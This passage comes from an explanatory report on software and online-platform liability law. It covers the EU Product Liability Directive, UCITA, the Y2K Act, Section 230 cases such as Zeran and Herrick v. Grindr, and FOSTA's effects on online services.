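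Congress passed no such law. The strategy set off a lively debate among academics and think tanks, but Musser finds that courts and legislators have given the subject little attention. The administration had more success with its purchasing rules. It required federal contractors to attest that they followed secure practices, and those that attested falsely could be penalised for defrauding the government. In June 2025 the Trump administration revoked much of a later order that had extended these requirements, saying the order favoured checklists over real investment in security. Musser thinks it would probably take another major cyberattack on the government to show whether this administration could be persuaded to support liability.

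The European Union has gone much further. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, replaces a 1985 directive and treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. A person harmed by a defective program doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can't exclude or limit its liability by contract, so the disclaimer that protected Timberline would have no effect on a claim under the directive. The manufacturer may also be liable for failing to supply a security update that the product needed to remain safe. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity is exempt.

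But the directive lets only individuals claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless they used it purely for work, and the destruction of data that they didn't use for work at all. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and would not compensate Mortenson for its bid, Delta for its cancelled flights, or Delta's passengers for their ruined holidays. The directive removes the contractual shield for harms where American victims already had the best chance in court, but it doesn't solve the economic loss problem.

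The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. A directive binds governments, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline can't rely on it directly against a private software company. Programs on sale before that date stay under the 1985 rules, which did not make clear whether software was a product.

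## Two statutes the software industry sought: UCITA and the Y2K Act

By the late 1990s most American courts enforced software licences, but under a sales law written for physical goods. Vendors twice asked legislators for firmer legal protection. Only two states enacted the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a permanent model law covering nearly every kind of software contract. In 1999 Congress passed the Y2K Act, a temporary statute covering a single kind of bug.

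### Who wrote UCITA

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafts model laws and urges states to adopt them. It sponsors the Uniform Commercial Code jointly with the American Law Institute, an association of lawyers, judges and professors. In 1995 a joint committee of the two began work on a new part of the Code for software.

Kaner (2000), in *Software Engineering and UCITA*, reports that the Institute voted in 1998 for a fundamental revision of the draft's approach to contracts, but the committee didn't make it. The Institute withdrew early in 1999. According to Braucher (2000), in *The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA)*, the two bodies had never before split on a Code project. The Conference renamed the draft UCITA and approved it that summer, though the Conference's president conceded that the draft had flaws and asked for a "field test" in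 the legislatures.

UCITA's backers included the Business Software Alliance and other trade groups, Compaq, DaimlerChrysler and the legal publishers West and Lexis. Kaner, a lawyer and software-testing expert who attended the drafting meetings from February 1996, objects to calling this the support of the software industry. More accurately, software publishers wanted the law, but many of the people who wrote software didn't. The two main professional societies for software engineers opposed it, and so did the Software Engineering Institute, which the Defense Department had set up to improve the way people write software.

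Attorneys general from 24 states, Federal Trade Commission staff, libraries, insurers and many large customers also objected to UCITA. The Society for Information Management (2003), which represented technology chiefs at more than 2,200 corporations, called it biased toward vendors.

### What UCITA would have changed

UCITA would have written the ProCD rule into statute, so that a vendor could show its terms after the customer had paid. It also classed software deals as licences rather than sales, which Braucher thought would make it unclear whether consumer laws about the sale of goods applied to them.

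The wholesaler that lost $400,000 to a bug in a $5,000 program illustrates UCITA's effect on remedies. Suppose the licence promises only a repair or a refund and separately excludes consequential damages, and the vendor provides neither a repair nor a refund. Under the existing Code, the wholesaler could argue that the broken promise should make the exclusion unenforceable too. Under UCITA, the exclusion survives if the licence expressly makes it independent of the promised remedy, so adding one sentence to the licence could save the vendor almost $400,000.

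Braucher also complained that UCITA didn't require vendors to disclose defects they knew about, and that it took no clear position against licences that banned customers from criticising a product. Such bans matter for safety because a vendor that can suppress bad reviews escapes pressure from customers as well as from courts.

Kaner predicted that the law would encourage publishers to "deliver shoddier products faster". He accepted that nobody knows how to write software without defects and that too much pressure to do so would kill the industry, so he didn't argue for unlimited liability. His prediction hasn't been confirmed. Comparing Virginia and Maryland with other states wouldn't test it well, because vendors sell the same program everywhere and can write one state's law into contracts with customers in another.

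### Whether it was an immunity

Press accounts sometimes made UCITA sound much stronger than it was. Fisher (2002) wrote in *Software Liability Gaining Attention*, an article in the trade magazine eWeek, that UCITA "guarantees vendors immunity from prosecution or civil suits" when hackers exploit their software.

The *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (2000) in the Code of Virginia governs agreements, so it doesn't bar a claim by someone who never accepted the licence, and it doesn't affect criminal prosecution. Courts can refuse to enforce unconscionable terms, and a customer who first sees the terms after paying must generally have a right to return the product. The code now voids most bans on public discussion of software sold to the general public, which addresses one of Braucher's complaints. A 2004 amendment leaves in place other laws on failing to disclose defects.

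Under the remedies clause in the Code of Virginia's *Contractual modification of remedy* (2000), a term excluding damages for personal injury is presumptively unconscionable if the program comes inside consumer goods, but a term excluding damages for commercial loss is not unconscionable. Mortenson, the contractor that underbid by $1.95 million, would therefore have lost an unconscionability argument under this clause. UCITA is best described as strong statutory support for disclaimers.

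UCITA did contain one small immunity, which excused a vendor from liability for losses caused by disabling a program with an "automatic restraint" after the contract ended. A vendor that wanted to shut off a customer's software remotely for breach of contract had to give 45 days' notice, and owed damages if it acted wrongfully. But the Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Uniform Computer Information Transaction Act* (2001), Virginia's official study, describes a loophole identified by Circuit City, an electronics retailer. A vendor that could end the contract at will could do so and then use the restraint, avoiding those requirements. The commission first rejected Circuit City's amendment to close the loophole, then unanimously adopted a revised one.

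### Why only two states enacted it

Virginia and Maryland both passed UCITA in 2000. Maryland's governor signed it in a package of laws that, according to FindLaw's *Maryland’s Year 2000 Technology Initiative* (2000), was meant to attract technology businesses. This was a weak reason for passing it because, as Braucher pointed out, a company could name Maryland law in its licence without moving there.

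That possibility alarmed other states, because their residents could be bound by UCITA even if their own legislatures had never voted for it. Iowa responded in 2000 with a so-called bomb-shelter law, which gives no effect to a contract's choice of another state's law if that law is UCITA. West Virginia and North Carolina followed in 2001 and Vermont in 2003, by which time twice as many states had blocked UCITA as had enacted it.

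The sponsors tried to win over opponents by adding exclusions to the act. The recording industry, for example, stopped fighting once the drafters exempted its transactions. Insurers and libraries were harder to satisfy, and they joined retailers, manufacturers and consumer groups in a coalition of more than sixty organisations that fought the act in over twenty states. In February 2003 the American Bar Association declined to take a position on UCITA, and a bill in Oklahoma died in committee (Insurance Journal, *UCITA Legislation Dies in Okla; NCCUSL Withdraws Resolution Before ABA*, 2003).

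That August the Conference stopped promoting UCITA. Its president, King Burnett, blamed "intense and incessant politics", according to the American Library Association's *NCCUSL Announces Decision on UCITA and Press Release* (2003). Miriam Nisbet, who led the opposing coalition, replied that the act itself was wrong, as well as the timing. The decision hurt vendors less than it might seem, because courts elsewhere kept enforcing their licences. UCITA was still in Virginia's code in July 2026.

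### A bug with a deadline

The Y2K problem arose because programmers in the 1950s and 1960s stored years as two digits to save computer memory, which was then very expensive. They expected someone to replace the programs long before 2000. A program that subtracts two-digit years to calculate the age of a person born in 1960 gets 39 in 1999 (99 − 60), but minus 60 in 2000 (0 − 60). Similar errors could disrupt bank records, billing systems and the chips inside machinery.

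Companies could help one another by sharing what they had tested and fixed, but many were reluctant. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* records that they feared lawsuits if their statements about readiness turned out to be wrong. Congress responded with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which President Clinton signed in October 1998. It gave limited protection to such statements, generally those made between July 1998 and July 2001. According to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Act Is Signed into Law*, a seller couldn't use it against a consumer who sued over statements in an advertisement or sales pitch. Congress later took a similar approach to sharing data about cyberattacks.

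The 1998 act protected a company's statements about the bug, but didn't protect the company from suits over the bug itself. In 1999, technology companies and general business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, lobbied for protection from those suits, and trial lawyers opposed them. Businesses were more united than they had been over UCITA, probably because insurers and banks were only customers under UCITA, but could easily be sued if their own computers failed in January 2000.

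The Clinton administration objected that early versions of the Y2K Act would cut off legitimate claims and weaken the incentive to make repairs, and it threatened a veto. After negotiations with the White House, both chambers approved a compromise on 1 July 1999, and Clinton signed it on 20 July. In *Statement on Signing the Y2K Act*, Clinton (1999) called it "extraordinary, time-limited legislation" and expected companies to continue their repairs.

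### How the Y2K Act worked

The U.S. *Y2K Act* (1999) covered suits brought after 1 January 1999 over date failures that occurred before 1 January 2003. It excluded claims for personal injury and wrongful death.

A customer who wanted damages first had to send a letter describing the defect, the loss and the remedy it wanted. The defendant had 30 days to reply. If it proposed a repair or offered mediation, it got another 60 days to carry that out before the customer could sue. If it didn't reply within the 30 days, the customer could sue at once. The defendant's reply couldn't serve as evidence of its liability, which made it safer to be frank. The deadline for suing stopped running during these waiting periods. A customer who wanted only a court order, such as an order to repair the program, didn't have to send the letter.

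The Act also changed who paid when several firms were at fault. Suppose a faulty chip shuts down a warehouse's refrigeration and spoils $400,000 of food. The chip maker is 20% responsible, and the installer, which is 80% responsible, has gone bankrupt. Under the traditional rule of joint liability, the warehouse could collect the whole $400,000 from the chip maker. Under the Act, the chip maker would owe its own share of $80,000 plus 20% of the $320,000 that the installer couldn't pay, for a total of $144,000. If it had been reckless, it would owe another $32,000. It would owe the whole loss if it had knowingly committed fraud or meant to cause the harm, or if the victim was a consumer suing alone over a household product or a person of modest means with a relatively large loss.

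This rule got a lot of attention, but it applied only to tort claims, and another section of the Act barred most tort claims for financial loss. The warehouse could sue because its food was physically ruined, but a firm that lost only sales generally couldn't sue in tort unless a contract provided for it. Congress imposed the economic loss rule nationwide for this one bug, even in states whose own version was weaker. It also told courts to enforce disclaimers and damage limits strictly, subject to existing state statutes on those terms and doctrines of unconscionability. For a business with a bad licence, these provisions probably mattered more than proportionate liability did. They temporarily gave vendors facing Y2K claims much of the certainty that UCITA's backers wanted for software defects in general.

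The Y2K Act limited punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim's loss, in two ways. It raised the standard of proof for all defendants, and it capped the damages at $250,000 or three times the victim's compensation, whichever was lower. The cap covered only businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees and individuals worth no more than $500,000, so it did not protect large software companies.

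The federal Y2K Act preempted, or overrode, inconsistent state rules that protected defendants less than it did. States could still give defendants more protection.

### Repairs, failures and lawsuits

The Commerce Department estimated in late 1999 that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the Y2K problem between 1995 and 2001. The date then passed without disaster. The Senate committee titled its final report *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted*, though Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reported the committee's finding that more failures had occurred than many people realised. Some organisations abroad had been too embarrassed to report theirs.

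The expected wave of lawsuits didn't come either. Some legal experts had predicted $1 trillion in legal costs and damages. IT World Canada reported that the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found fewer than 100 suits raising Y2K issues, and that only 18 of them invoked the Act.

Clinton signed the Y2K Act 165 days before the deadline, when large organisations had been working on repairs for years. The Act can't have caused repairs that firms had already made, though it might have helped with the last of them. Congress found that fear of lawsuits was keeping skilled firms away from repair projects. That is plausible, but a finding in a statute that business groups lobbied for isn't strong evidence.

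The small number of lawsuits doesn't establish whether the Act worked. There were few serious failures, so there was little to sue over with or without a shield. By mid-1999 plaintiffs had already filed "several scores" of suits, according to FindLaw's *Clinton-Congress Compromise Y2K Legislation to Muffle Litigation Fireworks Temporarily*. If that count and the auditors' total are comparable, most of the litigation began before the Act existed. But a count of lawsuits would miss any dispute that ended with a repair during the 90 days, so the Act could have worked better than the count indicates.

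Critics of shields can't draw much from the episode either. Firms kept repairing their systems after July 1999, but much of that work was on systems they relied on themselves. A company whose payroll program failed would suffer directly, whatever its customers could recover in court. The continued repairs therefore provide little evidence of how a shield affects care when defects mostly harm other people.

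### Was it a good design?

The repair period suited this bug unusually well because customers could test for the fault before it did any damage. A vendor that received a letter in September 1999 could fix the program by December. The wait made less sense later, since a vendor that received the letter after 3 October could use its full 90 days and still be working on the repair at New Year. Once a failure had destroyed a customer's records, a repair wouldn't bring back the lost business, though the customer could still sue for whatever the contract and the Act allowed. A right to repair before suit is most useful when people can find a fault early, and much less useful when the fault does all its harm within hours.

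The Act's narrow scope also limited the harm it could do. It protected the vendor of a badly tested program only against claims over date failures, so the vendor could still be sued over its other bugs. The Act also excluded personal injury claims, which kept full liability for the worst harms. A hospital that had to pay a patient injured by a date failure could still pursue the firm responsible without the Act's limits.

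The expiry date made sense because most of the danger was temporary. It also rightly put the burden on the industry, which would have had to go back to Congress and argue with evidence from the first few years if it wanted longer protection. When a shield is permanent, its opponents have to win a repeal, usually against firms that have come to depend on it.

The Y2K Act's weakest point is that vendors could receive most of its protection without having tried to fix anything. Congress could have required an effort, as it did elsewhere in the Act. A firm that missed certain federal monitoring or reporting requirements because of a date failure could escape a penalty only if it proved that it had made a reasonable, good-faith effort to prevent the failure and had told the regulator within 72 hours. This safe harbor lapsed in June 2000. For private lawsuits, the nearest equivalent was a rule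 that customers couldn't recover losses they could reasonably have avoided, for instance by following a vendor's published instructions. The rule rewarded vendors for publishing fixes, but not for preventing the fault.

The Act also did not distinguish between old products and new ones. There was a fair case for leniency toward a programmer who shortened years to two digits in 1965, but it's much harder to see why a vendor that sold a program with the same fault in December 1999 should have had the same protection.

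## Section 230: immunity for what users post

Three years before the Y2K Act, Congress gave websites a much broader liability shield, Section 230. It has no expiry date and applies no matter how careless a website's operator has been.

### The problem in 1996

In the early 1990s, companies such as CompuServe and Prodigy sold internet access and ran message boards for their subscribers. When a message defamed somebody, courts had to decide whether the service was more like a newspaper or a bookshop. A newspaper can be liable for a false accusation it prints, even if an outsider wrote it, whereas a bookshop is liable only if it knew or should have known what was in the book.

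In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), a federal court in New York treated CompuServe like a bookshop. A newsletter available through CompuServe had called a rival business a "start-up scam". The court found that CompuServe had no reason to know about the accusation, so it wasn't liable.

A New York trial court reached the opposite result in Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy (1995). An anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board had accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, and its president of fraud. The president pleaded guilty to financial crimes in 1999. Prodigy marketed itself as a family service, so it had rules about content and used software to filter out profanity. The court held that these controls made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper, and therefore liable for messages it had missed.

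Under these two rulings, moderating carried more legal risk than doing nothing. Suppose users post 1,000 defamatory messages a year, and moderators would catch 900 of them. A service that hired the moderators would be liable for the 100 they missed, while a service without moderators would publish all 1,000 and be liable for none, at least until somebody complained.

The Prodigy court anticipated this objection and guessed that customers would reward a cleaner service enough to cover the risk. Spier and Van Loo note that the only legal scholarship the court cited in support was an essay by a law student.

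*How to Fix Section 230* (Citron, 2023) notes that the ruling bound no other court. But it alarmed two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Chris Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, who feared that services would stop moderating to avoid liability. The services also wanted protection, and the technology sector had what one lawyer called an "army of lobbyists" arguing for it. No comparable industry lobbied for the people whom users might defame. Spier and Van Loo think this difference in lobbying power helps explain why platforms remained exposed to copyright suits, since film studios and record companies had plenty of influence in Washington.

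### What the statute protects

Cox and Wyden's amendment has two main parts. Subsection (c)(1) covers material that an online service leaves up, and forbids courts to treat the service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Under subsection (c)(2), a service isn't liable for removing, in good faith, anything it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that speech from government censorship.

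The rest of the Communications Decency Act mostly banned indecent material online. The Supreme Court struck down most of the Act in 1997 for violating the right to free speech, but Section 230 survived.

Although the heading above both parts refers to "Good Samaritan" protection, only (c)(2) mentions good faith. Because (c)(1) is an immunity rather than a safe harbor with conditions, a website gets the same protection regardless of whether it moderates posts, answers complaints or has operators who want a clean site.

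Section 230 doesn't block federal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, and since 2018 it hasn't blocked certain sex-trafficking claims. It also doesn't cover what a service writes itself. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that Roommates.com could be liable for making users choose from ready-made answers to questions that enabled illegal housing discrimination. The site kept its immunity for whatever users typed into the comments box. Lawyers now disagree about whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers.

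### After a complaint

Under the Cubby ruling, a service that learned of a defamatory message and left it up could be liable, as a bookshop could. The new statute had no explicit provision on complaints, so it was unclear whether a service was still protected after receiving one.

Kenneth Zeran's lawsuit against America Online (AOL) settled the matter for most courts. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous AOL user advertised items with slogans celebrating the attack. The ads told buyers to call Ken and gave Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with them, received many angry calls and threats. AOL took posts down when he complained, but new ones kept appearing. He sued AOL for doing too little.

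A federal appeals court ruled for AOL in 1997. It reasoned that a distributor who knowingly keeps a defamatory message in circulation is a kind of publisher, so (c)(1) applies. The judges also worried that if complaints created liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about.

That worry was reasonable. Suppose a message earns a service ten cents, and each complaint carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a lawsuit that costs $30,000 to get dismissed. Leaving the message up after a complaint then costs the service $30 on average, so it deletes the message without checking whether it's true.

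But the ruling also removed liability for what a service does after a complaint, when preventing harm takes the least effort because the victim has already found the message that the service would otherwise have to find among millions. A negligence rule could require a reasonable response to complaints without making the service liable for every message it decides to keep, but courts that follow Zeran don't consider whether the response was reasonable.

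Critics say that Congress never meant the immunity to go this far. Franks (2024) writes in *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks* that the original idea was to reward services that restrict harmful content. Citron quotes Cox as saying in 2018 that the law's purpose was "to help clean up the Internet". But Johnson and Castro (2021) report in *Fact Checking the Critiques of Section 230* that Cox and Wyden have both said the courts' broad reading matches their intentions. These accounts can both be true, because Cox and Wyden seem to have expected services to moderate once it was legally safe, but didn't make moderation a condition of immunity.

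Defendants who invoke Section 230 usually win. The legal scholar David Ardia found that courts granted immunity in 59.8% of 184 decisions from 1996 to 2009. *26 Words*, a 2021 undergraduate thesis by Zaher, a former technology company employee, put the figure at 79.3% of 140 federal decisions from 2010 to 2020. Ardia's sample included state courts and Zaher's didn't, which may explain some of the increase. Neither figure includes victims who never sued because they expected to lose.

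### What Grindr could decline to do

In an extreme case, Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr, alleging that a former boyfriend had set up fake profiles with nude photographs of Herrick and invitations to his home to act out rape fantasies. The profiles told visitors to treat any resistance as part of the fantasy. About 1,400 men turned up at Herrick's home or workplace over ten months, as many as 23 in a day. Herrick and others made about fifty complaints to Grindr and received only an automatic message thanking them for the report. Other platforms removed the fake profiles.

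Herrick argued that Grindr was defectively designed because it had no good way to keep out an abusive user, for instance by blocking the user's internet address. His claim was about the company's engineering rather than anyone's words. A federal court dismissed it in 2018, and an appeals court agreed in 2019. The judges held that Section 230 applied because the injuries came from what the former boyfriend had posted.

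Inserra (2026) gives Grindr's side in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230 Protections*, a paper from the libertarian Cato Institute. One disputed measure was blocking virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Grindr deliberately allowed them because some of its users live where homosexuality is illegal or stigmatised. A jury might well have accepted that explanation, but it doesn't justify leaving the fake profiles up or ignoring the emails, because deleting a fake profile in New York would not have endangered anyone abroad.

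A court applying negligence law could have considered each measure separately. It might have excused Grindr for allowing the networks but not for ignoring Herrick. Because the judges dismissed the case at the start, Grindr never had to disclose what its staff knew or what a better response would have cost.

A platform can even increase its legal risk by promising to help. In Barnes v. Yahoo (2009), Yahoo had promised Cecilia Barnes that it would take down harmful material about her, but did not. The court let Barnes sue over the broken promise, though not over the posts themselves. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a platform to send automatic replies instead of making promises to users.

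### Care under immunity

Large platforms moderate much more than Section 230 requires. Facebook disables over a billion accounts a year, mostly automatically. Under the Prodigy ruling, such screening might have made Facebook liable for everything it missed, so Section 230 seems to have made moderation legally safer for the company.

Section 230 didn't give platforms a motive to moderate. Johnson and Castro list three motives: protecting the brand, keeping advertisers, and keeping users. Each leads a platform to moderate where it would otherwise lose money. Advertisers pay to reach real people, so Facebook has a strong reason to remove fake accounts regardless of the law. The number of removals is also weak evidence of how many harmful posts remain or how the company treats victims who complain.

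Platforms can also quickly stop taking voluntary care. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company laid off many of its staff and cut back heavily on moderation. Advertisers did leave in late 2023, when the company, by then called X, stood to lose up to $75 million, but they were reacting to an antisemitic conspiracy theory that Musk himself had posted. A private person defamed by a stranger can't expect advertisers to react like that.

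Market incentives to remove harmful content are weakest for sites whose business depends on it. In 2013, Citron's research team counted 40 websites devoted to intimate images posted without consent, and by 2020 the number had passed 9,500. These sites make money from subscriptions and advertising, so removing the images would put them out of business. Johnson and Castro defend Section 230 but accept that market incentives have "little effect" on such sites. They point instead to public enforcement, such as the Federal Trade Commission's 2018 closure of the site MyEx, with a $2 million fine.

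Section 230 can't fully explain the increase, because it had been in force since 1996 and the web was growing anyway. Some of the sites would survive its repeal by moving abroad. Dutch police took down one of them, Anon-IB, in 2018, but it was back on a server in the United States by early 2020 and on one in Russia by January 2022.

Mainstream sites have used the immunity too. In Hassell v. Bird (2018), a law firm had won a defamation judgment against a Yelp reviewer, and the trial court had ordered the review removed. California's highest court held that Section 230 excused Yelp from obeying the order. Yelp had some reason to doubt the judgment, because the reviewer had never appeared in court to contest the claim, but removing the review would have taken almost no effort.

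Cox has since proposed ending protection for posts that a court has found defamatory. Inserra questions even this proposal, because defamation law varies between states and platforms might not know whether they had to search for copies of a post. Congress could address the second problem by requiring platforms to remove only the posts named in the court's order.

### Pornhub and the card companies

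For years a production company called GirlsDoPorn persuaded young women to appear in pornographic videos by promising that the videos would never go online. It then posted them on Pornhub, one of the largest pornography sites, where its channel drew more than 600 million views. Many of the women asked Pornhub to take the videos down. According to Spier and Van Loo, Pornhub left them up, but when it learned of litigation against GirlsDoPorn, it asked for a list of videos to remove.

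In January 2020 a California court awarded 22 of the women $12.8 million against GirlsDoPorn. The award included $8.5 million in compensation and about $1 million for profits from the videos, so the women lost over eight times what the company gained. GirlsDoPorn had moved money offshore and filed for bankruptcy, which left little for the women to collect. Spier and Van Loo think Section 230 would have blocked any claim against Pornhub before Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018.

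On 4 December 2020 a New York Times column described videos of rape and child abuse on Pornhub. Within days Pornhub announced that only verified users could upload videos. Visa and Mastercard then stopped handling payments on the site. On 14 December Pornhub removed everything that unverified users had already posted, which was around ten million videos and most of its collection.

Pornhub operated for over a decade without this safeguard and then introduced it in ten days, so it was clearly feasible. No court had ordered it. The column alone seems to have led Pornhub to stop new uploads from unverified users, but the site removed the old videos only after the card companies had stopped serving it. Fear of the law may have contributed, since the 2018 exception had exposed the site to some trafficking claims and federal criminal law had always applied. But those risks had existed for at least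 two years without prompting a similar change.

Other pressures can therefore make a platform take care even when it has immunity, but here they came late and had crude effects. The women in the GirlsDoPorn videos had no influence over Visa. Pornhub deleted lawful videos along with criminal ones because it chose what to delete by who had uploaded it, not by what it showed. This over-removal happened without a lawsuit, though it is the kind that defenders of Section 230 warn liability would cause. Even the new rule wouldn't reliably stop a business like GirlsDoPorn, which could prove its own identity while lying to the people it filmed.

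### Whether liability would work better

Spier and Van Loo argue that platforms should be liable, largely because the people who directly cause harm often can't pay for it. For example, Alex Jones, a broadcaster who told millions of people that the Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax, owes the victims' families more than $1.4 billion. Jones went bankrupt and reportedly offered $5.5 million a year for ten years, a total of less than 4% of the debt. YouTube carried Jones's videos for at least six years, and Section 230 protects it from the families' claims.

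Under their proposal, courts would ask what harm a platform could have prevented, and would usually apply negligence. Strict liability might be suitable for material such as child pornography, if even reasonable care couldn't prevent the harm. If a platform can't easily detect a problem, it might be liable only after someone complains. Courts could also raise damages when most victims don't sue. The 22 women who sued in the GirlsDoPorn case were among as many as 400 victims. The court awarded them $8.5 million, but if the others suffered similar losses, compensating all 400 would take about $155 million.

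Inserra replies that weakening Section 230 would bring back the incentives of the early 1990s, and platforms would either moderate very little or delete anything risky. The prediction that they would moderate very little assumes a return to the Prodigy rule. Under a negligence standard, a platform whose moderators caught 900 of 1,000 defamatory messages could use that record to show it had taken care.

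Inserra's point about legal costs is harder to answer. Citing Engine, a group that supports start-ups, the paper estimates that getting a case dismissed at the start typically costs $15,000 to $40,000, while gathering evidence and going to trial can cost hundreds of thousands. Negligence depends on what the platform did, so judges would dismiss fewer cases early. Meta could afford the longer cases, but a small forum might close. Spier and Van Loo would reduce damages to allow for the benefit that users get from a post, but the forum would still have to pay its lawyers even if it owed no damages.

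Spier and Van Loo doubt that liability would favour large firms. They cite a study of hazardous industries from 1967 to 1980 that found greater liability risk led to about 20% more small corporations. That finding isn't very reassuring, because firms may have been moving dangerous work into small companies with few assets so that victims would have nothing to collect.

Some defenders go further and say that platforms would win most of these cases without Section 230. According to an article on the technology blog Techdirt, the First Amendment would defeat most of them, but Section 230 gets the same result for $100,000 in legal costs instead of $5 million. If that's right, repeal would mostly benefit lawyers, because platforms would pay them more to win most of the same cases.

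Even if Congress repealed Section 230, platforms might owe nothing for terrorist recruitment or election disinformation, two of Spier and Van Loo's examples. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), relatives of a man killed by Islamic State accused platforms of aiding terrorism by leaving its material online. The Supreme Court rejected the claim without relying on Section 230. Brookings' *The Long Reach of Taamneh* reads the decision as rejecting the argument that platforms must moderate more to avoid liability. Victims of defamation and stalking would have a better chance, because the law already recognises claims against the people directly responsible.

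Inserra would prefer clearer rules for identifying anonymous users, so that victims can sue the people who harmed them. Such rules might have helped Zeran, but they wouldn't have helped Herrick, who knew who was behind the profiles and needed Grindr to delete them at once.

Under Citron's proposed compromise, sites that deliberately encourage stalking, harassment or intimate-image abuse would lose their immunity, and other platforms would keep it in such cases only if they took specified steps against the abuse. This would turn part of the immunity into a safe harbor, whose effect would depend on the steps Congress chose. A duty to read complaints and delete fake profiles would have covered Herrick's case, and even a small company could probably afford it.

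Congress has already imposed one duty of this kind. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid complaint from the person shown. Inserra objects that the Act has no penalty for false complaints, so platforms will delete lawful material to be safe. The judges in Zeran worried about the same problem, but it seems a better argument for penalising false complaints than for letting platforms ignore valid ones.

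### Studies of jobs and investment

Supporters often credit Section 230 with the success of the American internet industry, and the industry has commissioned much of the research on this. Google commissioned Oxera's *The economic impact of safe harbours on Internet intermediary start-ups* (2015) and helped choose the countries it covered. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The NTIA and Section 230* cites a 2017 report that NERA Economic Consulting produced for the Internet Association, a trade group. According to the Internet Association's *Economic Value of Internet Intermediaries and the Role of Liability Protections*, NERA estimated that the country would lose 4.25 million jobs and nearly half a trillion dollars of output over a decade if protection were weakened. The estimate covers the safe harbor for copyright as well as Section 230, so it doesn't measure the effect of Section 230 alone.

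Another trade association, NetChoice, co-published the Copia Institute's *Don't Shoot the Message Board* (2019), which says that hardly anyone had tried to collect economic evidence before. According to NetChoice's *Section 230 Enables American Innovation to Flourish, Igniting Investment Opportunities for Startups*, the main findings were that American internet companies were five times as likely as European ones to raise over $10 million in venture capital, and ten times as likely to raise over $100 million. Inserra adds that 28% of social media start-ups in the research succeeded, compared with just under 8% of digital music start-ups, which face more liability under copyright law.

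These gaps have other possible causes. Venture capital is easier to find in the United States than in Europe for most kinds of company, and music start-ups have to buy licences from record companies whatever the liability rule. The study's author, Mike Masnick, wrote on Techdirt, which he founded, that the study wasn't definitive and that many other factors affect start-ups. European law protects a host until it learns of illegal material, so the European comparison isn't between immunity and full liability.

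All this research measures growth, not safety. A website that sells stolen intimate images counts toward growth because it attracts customers and employs people, and the losses of the people in the images aren't subtracted. Section 230 may well have helped build a valuable industry, but these studies can't show whether that industry would have been much smaller if platforms had been required to respond to complaints like Herrick's.

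## What platforms did when immunity was narrowed or avoided

It's hard to tell whether platforms would treat people like Herrick better if victims could sue, because so few victims can. But since 2018 some platforms have faced more legal risk. Congress made an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking, and Germany began fining platforms that mishandled complaints. American plaintiffs also found that they could sometimes avoid the immunity by suing over a product's design instead of what its users posted.

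### FOSTA and the services that closed

In the mid-2010s Backpage, a classified advertising site, dominated the American market for online sex adverts. Three young women sued it because traffickers had advertised them there when they were children. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred their claims.

Congress responded with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which became law on 11 April 2018. Despite Section 230, it lets victims sue platforms under federal trafficking law and lets states prosecute on similar grounds. It also created a federal crime of running an online platform with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promoted the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregarded sex trafficking.

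Some services acted before the president signed the bill. Craigslist closed its entire personals section on 23 March 2018, telling users that it couldn't take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit banned several forums for escorts and their customers the same week. Pounced.org, a small volunteer-run personals site for furries (fans of animal characters with human traits), also closed.

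Moderators could have done little to make these services safe from prosecution. Justice Department officials told Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that adverts rarely if ever reveal that someone is under age or being forced (*Sex Trafficking*, 2021). Suppose a personals section earns $2 million a year and exposes its owner to $6 million in expected legal costs. Moderators would cost $1 million but only halve the legal costs, because trafficking adverts look much like the others. The section would lose $4 million without moderators and $2 million with them, so the owner would close it, even if lawful users got far more than $2 million of benefit from it. If moderators could prevent 90% of the legal costs, the section would make $400,000 and stay open. Liability is therefore more likely to make a firm leave a market when the available precautions don't work well.

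The services that left may also have overestimated their legal risk. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in a case against Reddit that victims must show the website itself knowingly took part in trafficking. In 2023 another appeals court interpreted the new crime as covering only people who aid and abet prostitution. Craigslist had closed its personals years earlier, before it was clear how courts would interpret the law.

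Prosecutors rarely used the new crime FOSTA created. GAO found 11 federal cases against operators of commercial sex platforms between 2014 and 2020, and only one included charges under FOSTA. The others relied mostly on older racketeering and money-laundering laws. One person sought damages under FOSTA, and a court dismissed that case in March 2021. In Filter's *Federal Watchdog*, Gretta Goodwin of GAO cautioned that three years might be too soon to call the law useless. GAO did not count suits under the older trafficking law, which Section 230 had previously blocked.

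FOSTA's effect on the market is hard to isolate, because federal authorities seized Backpage on 6 April 2018, five days before the law took effect. They could do so because Section 230 had never blocked federal prosecutions. GAO concluded that nobody could attribute the changes that followed to one event or the other. Operators closed their sites or moved servers and domain registrations abroad, mainly to European countries where prostitution is legal. Buyers and sellers spread out over many smaller platforms and social media, and investigators found evidence harder to collect.

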